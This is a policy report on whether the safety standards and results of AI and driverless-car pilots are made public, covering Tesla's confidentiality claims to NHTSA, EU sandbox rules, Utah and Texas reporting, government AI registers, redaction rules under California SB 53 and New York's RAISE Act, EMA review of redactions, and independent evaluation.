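In comments on the renewal of NHTSA's order, Consumer Reports (2026) accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets but argued that companies should almost never be able to keep their account of a public crash confidential. NHTSA received 14 comments, most of which supported renewing the order with various changes, and decided to keep it as it was.

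The courts have given Tesla a good deal of support. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA for fuller data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla objected that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self-driving crash data disclosure*. A federal court in Washington ruled on 25 March 2026, and FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the result:

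- NHTSA could withhold Tesla's version data and narratives.
- It had not justified withholding whether Tesla's cars were inside their operational design domain. The parties still disagreed about whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.
- It had not justified withholding other manufacturers' data, because it had to show how each company treated its own information.
- It needed to explain the privacy interest in crash locations, which the judge thought was barely more than minimal.

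The court held that Tesla could reasonably rely on NHTSA's history of "routinely" granting its confidentiality requests. An agency that approves such requests without much scrutiny can therefore strengthen later ones, which should worry anyone who wants more disclosure. Utah's promise to classify Doctronic's application as a protected record could have a similar effect if the Office repeats it in every contract.

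Delay can also help the company. Under its own rules, NHTSA should decide a confidentiality claim within 20 working days after someone requests the record, or 30 in unusual circumstances. In *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), another case about Tesla records, summarized by the Department of Justice, the requester argued that a claim expires if the agency misses that deadline. The court sided with NHTSA, so a claim stays in effect until the agency decides it.

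Two months after the Post ruling, Tesla released all 17 robotaxi crash narratives, apparently by choice, since it had just won the right to keep similar ones secret. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, which suggests that secrecy had made Tesla look worse than the facts did.

A few of the narratives did contain bad news. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, in July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. Utah's prescribing pilots also depend on handing difficult cases to a human, and someone who reads only how often a system asks for help would not learn that the help had gone wrong.

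### What Tesla told the regulator about its robotaxis

The closest federal equivalent to a pilot proposal is Tesla's reply to a letter of 8 May 2025. Tesla planned to start a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, the following month, and in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) the agency asked it nine sets of questions. Among other things, NHTSA wanted to know:

- what level of performance the cars had to reach before driving with supervision, and before driving without it
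- how Tesla counted the occasions when a human had to intervene, and what the current figures were
- what the car would do after a crash or a system failure, and how it would deal with police and firefighters
- who at Tesla decided that the system was safe enough, and who could change the thresholds
- how the cars would cope with fog, sun glare and rain

Outsiders would learn more about the safety standard from good answers to NHTSA's questions than from Doctronic's whole proposal. But on 20 June, two days before the service opened, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its response confidential. The agency said federal law restricts its ability to release information that companies label as confidential (Shepardson, 2025).

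Tesla argued, in part, that people could use the information to "smear" its brand, Zafar reports in *Tesla Says Confidential Robotaxi Information Could “Smear” Its Brand*. It is hard to see how a concern about bad publicity could justify withholding a rule for stopping in fog. Tesla may well have had better arguments for withholding the design of its sensors and software, which NHTSA had also asked about.

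NHTSA followed up with Tesla on 1 July. It asked about the size of the fleet, among other things, and its staff sought a ride in one of the cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla replied in meetings later that month. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla's confidentiality claim covered the entire response, so there was no public version, whereas Waymo had given California a redacted copy of its own material.

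Tesla also sought confidentiality when NHTSA began checking its crash reports. NHTSA opened an audit in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because it had found numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. Tesla claimed confidentiality for marked parts of its answer in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) made a similar claim for data on eight reported crashes, on the grounds that the material would reveal how its software works and how the company investigates incidents. The second reason is almost the same as one Waymo gave in 2022.

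The public can therefore read the regulator's questions but very few of the answers. A city or a journalist can still ask Tesla the same questions directly, and other regulators could copy most of them for their own pilots.

### The Austin emails

In February 2025, Reuters instead asked the city of Austin for records about Tesla's planned robotaxi service. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Moves To Block City Of Austin From Releasing Robotaxi Information* (2025) reports that the city referred the request to the Texas attorney general on 7 April, and that nine days later Tesla's lawyer objected to the release of emails that Tesla said contained confidential business information or trade secrets.

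Tesla argued that releasing the documents would reveal its "deployment procedure, process, status and strategy" and "irreparably harm Tesla", according to Reuters' *Tesla seeks to block city of Austin from releasing records* (2025). An official in Austin's law department said the city took no position on whether the information was confidential, but had to ask for a ruling once a company claimed it was.

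Tesla had some reason to hope for a favorable ruling, because in a separate matter in 2022 the Texas Attorney General had told a city to withhold some of the company's commercial information on the grounds that releasing it would cause Tesla substantial competitive harm. News outlets do not appear to have reported how the attorney general ruled on the robotaxi emails. Reuters was still waiting in early June, about two weeks before the first paid rides.

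Austin and the California DMV both stayed neutral. This is understandable, because a city lawyer may not know whether an email about pick-up zones would help a competitor. But if the agency stays neutral, only the company can say anything specific about the documents, because the requester has not seen them.

### What carries over to other AI pilots

An office that runs AI pilots could easily adapt NHTSA's list of three fields. It could tell applicants which parts of the form it will always publish and require them to bracket the individual words they want withheld in the rest. Tesla's 17 blank narratives show that someone also has to reject confidentiality claims that cover an entire answer.

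Other parts of the driverless-car record are harder to apply to other AI pilots, mainly because people can see a crash. NHTSA justified publishing most of its form on the grounds that similar information was already widely available from police and crash databases. Even while the narrative sections of Tesla's reports were blank, the public fields showed that its robotaxis had been in incidents involving a cyclist and a bus, so reporters knew what to ask about. But a patient whose kidneys get worse over several months may never connect this with the renewal of an unsuitable prescription, and someone who wrongly loses a benefit may assume that the rules worked against them.

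Companies can also miss harm. The federal order requires them to report a crash only once they have "notice" of it. Consumer Reports points to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called. Doctronic's contract has a similar gap, because the company must report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. Since a carmaker can take a month to learn of a fatal crash, Doctronic could easily never learn of a bad drug interaction at a patient's home. Random checks by physicians are a better way to find such cases than waiting for complaints.

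Outsiders can also use the federal reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by insurers, did this. The researchers first had to clean up the data, because companies had been reporting scrapes that a human driver would ignore, while around half of ordinary crashes go unreported. The results favored Waymo, so publication gave the company independent support that it could not have produced itself. A similar study of AI prescribing would need data on how often doctors' own renewals go wrong, and those errors have no equivalent of a police crash report.

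Medical privacy is the other big difference. The judge in the Post case saw only a slight privacy interest in where a crash took place. A patient's illnesses, medicines and side effects are much more sensitive, so a prescribing pilot could not publish its case narratives the way Waymo does. It could publish the type of drug, the mistake and how serious the consequences were, which is roughly the detail a crash report would keep if its narrative were cut to two sentences.

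## What must governments publish about AI trials and the AI systems they use?

NHTSA publishes crash reports on a schedule, so a reporter can find out how many robotaxis crashed last month without filing a request. Several governments have similar duties to publish information about AI sandboxes or the AI systems that public bodies use. Very few of these duties cover the safety standard, and most sandbox reports come out after people have used the system.

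### Europe's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to open an AI sandbox. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The new deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October.

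Article 57 of the Act provides for three documents that matter here:

- The **sandbox plan** is the closest equivalent to Utah's Schedule B. The company and the national authority agree on it before the trial starts. Article 57 does not require anyone to publish it.
- The **exit report** covers what the company did, the results and the lessons. The authority writes it at the end, and may publish it only if both the authority and the company explicitly agree.
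- The **annual report** covers the sandbox as a whole, including incidents and good practice. The authority must put it online, in full or as an abstract, starting a year after the sandbox opens.

Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. It has applied since August 2025, two years before the last sandboxes have to open.

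The European Commission adopted the detailed sandbox rules on 10 November 2026. Their preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), calls for "a wide dissemination of the outcomes" but also for authorities to respect Article 78. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the draft that went out for comment in December 2025, has more on how the two might fit together, although the final articles may differ:

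- The company identifies, "to the best of their ability", which information in the sandbox plan might be confidential.
- Unless the plan marks information as confidential, the authority presumes that it can disclose it.
- The authority gives the company its exit report within two months of the end of the trial. If the company agrees to publication, the authority must put the report on a central EU website without undue delay.
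- If the company refuses, the authority may still publish key findings that contain nothing confidential.

The presumption is the best part of the draft for outsiders. A company that forgets to label its pass marks confidential would have trouble objecting later. But unlike Utah's records law, the draft does not require the company to give reasons, so it could easily label everything confidential. Even when the presumption applies, disclosure is optional, because the authority "may" publish findings.

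The plan might not include a pass mark. The draft requires the plan to cover the trial's objectives, its end date and, where the risks justify it, safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. If the company will test the system in real-world conditions, the plan must also include a testing plan. An authority could insist on a required level of performance, but the draft does not list one, so a plan without performance figures would meet its requirements.

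The reports are also poorly timed for anyone taking part in a trial. Suppose a country opens its sandbox on 2 August 2027 and a company begins a 12-month test the same day. The first annual report would come in August 2028 at the earliest, just as the test ends. Under the draft, the company would receive its exit report by early October 2028, and the public would see it only if the company agreed.

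Companies have a reason to want an exit report even if they never publish it. According to the preamble of the final rules, authorities should take exit reports into account "positively" when they check whether a product meets the AI Act's requirements, to speed up the check. The EU could have offered that benefit only to companies that agree to publication, which would have rewarded openness without forcing anyone to disclose a trade secret.

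The EU can offer companies less in exchange for disclosure than Utah can. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the sandboxes cannot relax legal rules and that completing one creates no presumption that a company's product complies. Ahern lists both limits, along with confidentiality, as concerns that might keep companies away. A Utah company gets permission to do something otherwise illegal, and it seems fair to ask for more disclosure in return for that than for the advice an EU sandbox provides.

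Companies may also be able to choose which country's sandbox to join, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises the possibility that they will deliberately pick less stringent ones. If one authority published key findings and its neighbour did not, a company that wanted to avoid publicity could choose the neighbour. Common rules reduce this problem only where they impose a duty, and the draft leaves the publication of key findings to each authority.

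On 4 December 2026, EU countries agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields, including sandboxes that grant temporary exemptions from the law. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, governments should keep administrative burdens low. The principles are only a recommendation, but they may matter more to patients than Article 57, because a European version of Doctronic's pilot would need such an exemption.

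### Tests outside a sandbox

The AI Act also lets companies test some high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox, for up to six months, which can be extended once by the same length. Under Article 60, the company must first register the test in an EU database and include a summary of its testing plan. A pass mark would be most useful at this stage, before the test begins.

But unless the company agrees to make the entry public, only the Commission and the national market surveillance authorities can see it. Participants must receive the registration number when they consent to the test, so they could have the number but be unable to read the entry.

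Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, since a company might not want competitors to know about a product before its launch. But that is a better reason for withholding the product's name or design than for withholding the conditions for stopping the test.

### Spain and the United Kingdom

Spain set up an AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. The confidentiality duty under Spain's rules is permanent. Trade secrets can outlast a trial, but most eventually lose their value. A pass mark from a 2025 trial will be of no use to a competitor in 2040, though a historian or an injured person's lawyer might still want it. A duty with an expiry date, which the company could ask to extend, would protect the real secrets nearly as well.

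Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, did publish guidelines in December 2025 that drew on early sandbox experience (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Other companies can use them to learn how to test a system or set up human oversight. But such guidance only describes how to choose a good standard in general, and a person affected by a particular system needs to see the standard that applied to that system.

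The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is more open and normally publishes a report when an organisation leaves its sandbox. One report covers Onfido, which checks identities by comparing faces with documents and wanted to reduce bias in its system. Another covers Yoti, which estimates people's ages from their faces. The reports name the company, describe the product and explain the legal questions, so they are far more specific than a set of guidelines.

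The ICO's sandbox reports are not safety standards, because the sandbox is about the handling of personal data. A report can explain whether a company may lawfully use photographs to train its system and still omit the error rate at which the company would have to stop. The reports are also published at the end of a company's time in the sandbox.

The ICO has been less open about what companies submit when they apply. In response to a request for details of the last five sandbox applications, it withheld part of the information. The log entry, ICO's *IC-350811-D0K8* (2025), is dated 16 January 2025 and records the outcome as "Information partially withheld", with no reasons. This is only one request, and the requester did receive some of the information, but it fits the pattern in Utah, where the application file stays closed and a later document may become public.

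### What Utah must tell its legislators

Utah posts its pilot agreements in practice, but the law only requires the Office to cover them in its annual report to legislators, due before 30 November. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), known as H.B. 320 and in force since 6 May, created this duty by adding signed regulatory mitigation agreements to the report's required contents. The same item covers joint interpretation agreements, a new type of contract that clarifies how an existing law applies to an AI system.

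Before the amendment, the law required the Office to cover the programme's findings, participation and outcomes, but it didn't specifically mention agreements. The new item is therefore a modest improvement, but it doesn't specify how much detail the Office must give about each agreement, so a list of company names would arguably be enough. The bill also doesn't require the Office to publish the report, although the Office treats it as a public document.

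An annual report also works badly for pilots that last 12 months. If the Office signs an agreement on 1 December, it can wait until late the following November to report it, by which time the first term is almost over. An agreement signed in October would appear within weeks, but only because the reporting deadline is closer.

H.B. 320 also deleted a requirement that the Office "work with participants to establish benchmarks and assess outcomes". The Office still negotiates benchmarks in practice, and they could count as safeguards, which every agreement must specify. But a legislator who objects that an agreement has no pass mark can no longer cite statutory language on benchmarks.

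Two other parts of the bill could help outsiders more than the annual report does:

- **Consumer disclosures.** The Office must make rules on what companies have to disclose to consumers. It could use such a rule to make every company show its exclusions, pass marks and latest results to patients before they start. It would not need a new law for this.
- **Audits.** The Office must regularly audit how a company uses its AI system while an agreement is in force. The bill borrows its definition of "audit" from GRAMA, under which final audit reports are normally public. That makes it easier to argue that the results of these audits are public too, though someone may still have to ask for them.

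I expect a consumer disclosure to be more useful than an audit report, because it reaches the patient before the renewal and an audit report comes later. The disclosure would also avoid most arguments about the application file, since the company would publish the numbers itself under a rule it knew about when it applied.

### Texas and the federal proposal

Texas also relies on an annual report to legislators, in which the department that runs its AI sandbox must give the number of participants, the overall performance and effects of the systems they tested, and any changes to the law it recommends. The companies' quarterly reports contain much better information, but they go to the department, which must protect anything in them that counts as sensitive.

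Information about overall performance is of limited use to someone affected by one system. If nine systems work well and the tenth wrongly refuses people's applications, the average could still look good. The Texas duty suits a legislator deciding whether to keep the sandbox, which is presumably what its drafters intended.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. A company would have to describe the risks of its product and how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal.

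The bill would require companies to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and the White House office to send Congress a yearly account of the rules it had waived. That account would help Congress find outdated regulations, which is one of the bill's purposes. But users could not learn from a yearly count of waivers what level of performance a company had promised in return for one.

Public Citizen, which also supported the Utah medical board's call for a suspension, opposed the bill, saying it would put the public at risk to benefit large technology companies. The objection is stronger here than in Utah because the waivers would last longer. An unpublished pass mark is a temporary problem in a 12-month pilot, but after ten years a waiver would be more like the ordinary rule. Supporters can answer that many federal regulations predate modern AI and that a company with a waiver would still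 be liable for harm under other laws. Neither point justifies keeping the waiver's conditions private. Unless Congress passes the bill first, it will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

### Registers of AI that governments use

Other rules require public bodies to publish registers of the AI they use in their own work, such as software used to detect benefit fraud. These registers matter for AI pilots because a government may run the pilot itself, as with Medicare's WISeR. They also have a longer record, so it is possible to check whether agencies comply.

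The EU's database of high-risk systems comes closest to publishing a safety standard. Before a company sells a system for one of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a public benefit, it must register the system and describe its purpose and how it works. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use. Most entries will be public, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

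The company must normally upload its instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act requires these to state the system's expected accuracy and the metric used to measure it. A reader would therefore learn how well the system performed in testing, though not what score it needed to pass. Most of the sandbox rules provide less information than this.

The database has two limits for the cases in this report. The rules for the listed high-risk uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. Also, an AI system that renews prescriptions would probably count as a medical device. Medical devices fall under a separate part of the Act, which does not require registration in this database, and the high-risk rules for them start in August 2028.

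**The UK's register** uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools. Each record covers who owns the tool, what it does, how humans oversee it, what data it uses and what could go wrong. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

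The early results were poor. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the register in January 2025, almost a year after the duty began. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 37% of 87 government bodies, or about 32, said they were using AI. That is about one record per body, even counting the records that came from police forces and others outside central government. Not every AI system falls within the standard, so these numbers don't give an exact rate of compliance, but they leave little doubt that many records were missing.

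The number of records has grown since then, but it matters more whether departments register the tools people most need to know about. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found signs of bias in a system that flags possible fraud in claims for benefit advances. The department's analysis came out through a freedom-of-information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, rather than through the register. Because the standard is government policy rather than statute, a department that leaves a tool out faces embarrassment at most.

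A department could include a pass mark in its record, because the template has room for details of how well a model performs. It could even publish the record during the pilot. But nothing requires it to distinguish the pass mark from the result the model achieved.

### Gaps in the American inventories

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The current instructions are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, roughly those where the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. These uses need safeguards such as testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight.

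People can use the inventories to find out that a system exists. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. For high-impact uses, the entries also show whether the agency has completed the required steps. A patient could learn that an agency tested a system, but the agency doesn't have to include the test score or the minimum passing score in the entry.

Accuracy has been a problem from the start. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of them. Some entries lacked basic details such as the stage of development, and a few described systems that were not AI. Those inventories came before M-25-21, and agencies have had more practice since.

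M-25-21 also lets an agency run a small, time-limited pilot of a high-impact AI system without meeting all the minimum safeguards, as long as its chief AI officer certifies and tracks the pilot and people can, where possible, choose whether to take part. Agencies need some room to experiment, and completing every assessment before a trial would be hard. But people in the pilot may have fewer documented protections than people who use the finished system, when the agency knows least about how well the system works.

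**California** passed a law in 2023 that requires its Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. The law covers systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with significant effects, including decisions about health care, employment and criminal justice. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies about such systems. Its first inventory contained none, according to a May 2025 report by CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state government.

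This is hard to believe. California's prison system uses COMPAS, the risk-scoring program whose New York version Martha Rayner tried to examine in court. CalMatters also pointed to the state's unemployment agency, which had used software to score claims for signs of fraud. In late 2020, the agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, and about 600,000 of them, more than half, later turned out to be legitimate. A list of high-risk systems should reveal errors on this scale.

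The Department of Technology relied on agencies to report whether their own systems were high-risk. An agency might reason that COMPAS isn't high-risk because it only provides a score and a prison official makes the final decision. That reasoning looks wrong, because the law covers systems that merely assist a human, but nobody outside the agency had to approve it. Reporting a high-risk system would have brought the agency more work and attention, while wrongly leaving one out seems to have had no immediate consequences.

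A sandbox has an advantage over these registers because the government already knows which companies are in it. Utah signed a contract for each of its pilots, so it doesn't have to survey 200 agencies to find them. It could publish every pass mark on the day it signs, and an omission would be easy to notice.

### Which rules would have revealed a pass mark in time?

The table applies each regime to a pilot with an agreed pass mark. It also includes Utah's practice of posting agreements for comparison, although H.B. 320 does not require Utah to post them.

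| Regime | What the public gets | When | Pass mark public before the first user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox, exit report | The report, if the company and the authority agree | After the trial | No |
| EU sandbox, annual report | Results and incidents for the whole sandbox, or an abstract | From a year after the sandbox opens | No |
| EU test outside a sandbox | A summary of the testing plan, if the company consents | Possibly before the test | Only if the company consents and the summary includes it |
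| EU high-risk database | A description and, for most systems, expected accuracy | Before the company sells the system | No, but possibly the accuracy it reached in testing |
| Spain's sandbox | General guidelines | After early trials | No |
| ICO sandbox | A report on each participant, mostly about data protection | After the trial | No |
| UK algorithm register | A description of the tool, its oversight and its risks | When the department publishes the record | Only if the department chooses to include it |
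| Utah's annual report | Findings and agreements, in as much detail as the Office chooses | Before 30 November each year | Only if the dates happen to fit and the Office includes it |
| Texas's annual report | Number of participants and overall performance | Once a year | No |
| SANDBOX Act, as proposed | A yearly account to Congress of waived rules | Once a year | No |
| US federal inventories | A list of uses, with the status of safeguards for high-impact ones | Once a year | No |
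| California's inventory | A list of high-risk systems, with none in the first edition | Once a year | No |
| Utah's posting of agreements (voluntary) | The agreement and the redacted proposal | After signing | Yes for Legion; no for Doctronic, whose signed agreement has no pass mark |

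## Who should decide what a company may redact?

Even fairly open disclosure rules usually let somebody black out part of a document before the public sees it. Utah, for example, posts a redacted version of each successful company's proposal. How much readers learn depends on who makes the redactions and whether anyone checks them.

A government can let the company redact its own document and explain why, or it can review each redaction itself. It can also rely on an independent evaluator who reads everything and publishes a conclusion, or on special hardware that checks an AI system's behaviour without exposing the system. To compare these designs, suppose an AI system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases before supervision loosens, and the company wants to redact this pass mark from the public version.

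### The company redacts its own document

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. A start-up that renews prescriptions would normally fall outside the law, but a state could apply its redaction rules to any AI pilot.

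*California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (AGORA, 2025) lets a company redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the company must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

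The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised this approach in the bills that became the two laws and in similar bills in Michigan and Illinois. A lawful redaction can hide what readers most need. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that rivals could copy from the basic idea alone, it could redact the whole description, and nobody outside could judge whether the test was any good. Companies can also redact material that isn't a trade secret. Often only a court can settle whether something qualifies,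 so a company has a strong incentive to redact first and wait to see if anyone objects, and the bills provided no procedure for objecting.

Hattingh proposed two changes:

- **A public-interest exception.** A company could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them.
- **A review.** The company would send its redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work roughly like this, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

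The final laws include neither. The attorney general in either state could still argue that a document with unnecessary redactions violates the law, and seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem without seeing the redacted text. A public-records request would not help either, because neither law requires the company to give the state the full version.

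New York ended up with less checking than it had planned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a law under which state officials would get unredacted safety protocols and an independent auditor would review compliance every year. The amended text has neither requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also notes that the audit was dropped. The state's new AI office may consider regulations requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which could restore some of this access.

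A company that writes a vague document may not need to redact anything. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not expressly require the numbers. New York requires the description to be "in detail", which is a little stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early in carrying out the law.

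Safety reports from before SB 53 varied widely in detail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Meta's public account of whether its Llama 3.1 model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was a single sentence saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave figures for versions with and without safeguards. Some companies have also published pass marks. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit for deployment of fewer than one answer to every 20 restricted queries. xAI is fighting California's training-data law in court, but it evidently did not consider this number too valuable to publish.

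Under the California and New York rules, the company with the 95% pass mark could black out the number, write "performance threshold, trade secret" beside the gap, and keep the original in its files. A court would probably reject that claim, but the claim might never reach one. Readers would at least learn that a pass mark exists and could ask about it.

### The regulator reviews each redaction

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, lets companies propose redactions but makes the final decision. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, the agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. The reports include the trial protocol and statistical methods, so readers can compare the result with the target the company set beforehand, which they cannot do for Doctronic.

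The company sends the agency a version with its proposed redactions marked and a written justification for each piece of information it considers commercially confidential. The agency presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. It rejects a redaction if the information is already public or not innovative, if disclosure would be in the public interest, or if the company's justification is irrelevant or insufficient. Separately, companies must anonymise the reports to protect patients' privacy.

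In the first year of publication, from October 2016, the agency released reports on 50 medicines, totaling about 1.3 million pages. It accepted commercial redactions on only about 130 of those pages, or 0.01%. Apparently few of the drug companies' many valuable secrets were in the clinical reports, though some companies may have kept sensitive details out because they knew the agency would publish them.

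Companies have challenged the agency's general approach in court. On 22 January 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU decided two cases, *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* and *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA*. The first concerned a report on a trial of a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the second concerned reports on toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment. Outsiders had requested the reports under the EU's general rules on access to documents, which are separate from the publication policy. The agency had removed some passages and decided to release the rest.

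The Court held that the agency did not have to presume, as the companies wanted, that the reports were confidential as a whole. A company must explain specifically how releasing a passage would damage its commercial interests, and the risk has to be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended the opposite result.

The main drawback is delay. The PTC case ended more than four years after the agency had decided to release the report. The agency's target for routine publication is 60 days after the European Commission authorises a drug, but it suspended this work in late 2018 because of its move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote. It resumed publication for COVID-19 products in 2020, but not for other new drugs until September 2023. A busy agency can easily put off disclosure that depends on staff time.

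Redactions in an AI pilot should be much easier to review. The EMA's records for its first 50 medicines averaged 26,000 pages per medicine, while Doctronic's proposal has ten pages. A Utah official could probably check the redactions in an afternoon. The Office could rule on every redaction before it signs an agreement, rather than waiting for a records request, and publish a short reason for each one it accepts.

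A company would struggle to justify redacting the 95% pass mark under the EMA's criteria, because the number involves no innovation and patients have an obvious interest in it. But regulators are not always neutral about redactions. An office that had agreed to a low pass mark might want to hide it as much as the company does. Reviews by the regulator therefore work better when an outsider can appeal, as in Utah.

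### An independent evaluator reads everything

An evaluator can examine a company's secrets without giving them to competitors, which is why Utah and several other governments want more outside evaluation. Illinois has gone furthest for frontier AI. Its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI companies to have annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits cover the companies' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

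Readers of an audit have to take its conclusion on trust unless the evaluator publishes enough to check it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the public should know how much time and access an evaluator had, whether the company paid for the work, and what the evaluator could not disclose. Their example is Epoch AI, a research group that tested OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, but Epoch's contract barred Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced the model. The scores may have been sound, but readers needed to know about the arrangement to judge them.

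For an AI pilot, an evaluator would also need to publish:

- the version of the system it tested
- the number of cases, and who chose them
- the pass mark, and any change to it during the pilot
- the results with and without the safeguards
- anything the evaluator asked for and did not get

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers of frontier models should report test results both with and without safeguards, because each can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be able to help an attacker who gets around the refusals. A model with no dangerous knowledge may be harmless even if it refuses nothing, but its weak safeguards would be a bad sign for the next, more capable version. At the time, outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies did not give them access to versions without safeguards.

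In a prescribing pilot, the physician is the safeguard against the AI system's errors. Suppose the system wrongly recommends ten of 250 renewals and physicians catch nine. An evaluator who counts only the prescriptions that reached a pharmacy would find an error rate of 0.4%, but the system's own error rate is 4%. The system's own rate matters more once physicians stop checking prescriptions before they go out.

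An audit can also be accurate and still give readers very little information. Suppose an evaluator checks 200 cases and physicians agreed with the system in 188, or 94%. The system would fail with a pass mark of 95%. But if the company and the regulator had quietly lowered it to 90%, the evaluator could truthfully report that the system "met its agreed standard". An evaluator who cannot publish the pass mark should at least say whether it changed and whether it was high enough.

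Hattingh doubts that auditors are the right people to police redactions, because a private auditor chosen by the developer, with a much broader job to do, may have neither the interest nor the expertise to decide what is really a trade secret. Evaluators are probably better at testing the system than at ruling on the company's legal claims. There may also not be enough of them yet, since Ziosi concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

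### Hardware that checks without exposing the model

Computer scientists have proposed a way to reduce how much anyone has to trust the company or its auditor. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype sandbox that produces evidence of an AI system's behaviour while keeping the model secret. They designed the sandbox with the EU's AI Act in mind, because EU authorities must both supervise a trial and protect the company's source code and trade secrets.

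KNOX runs the AI system inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the memory, so even the server's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement of what software it loaded, and a regulator can check the signature against the chip maker's certificate.

Applied to a simple clerical task in a prescription pilot, KNOX would work like this:

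1. A planning model reads the request before it sees any outside material, and lists the exact actions the task needs. For instance, the system should read the photo of a pill bottle, look up the patient's pharmacy record and send a summary to a physician.
2. KNOX turns the list into a manifest, which also covers the operating-system functions the task may use, the privacy law that applies and the conditions for stopping.
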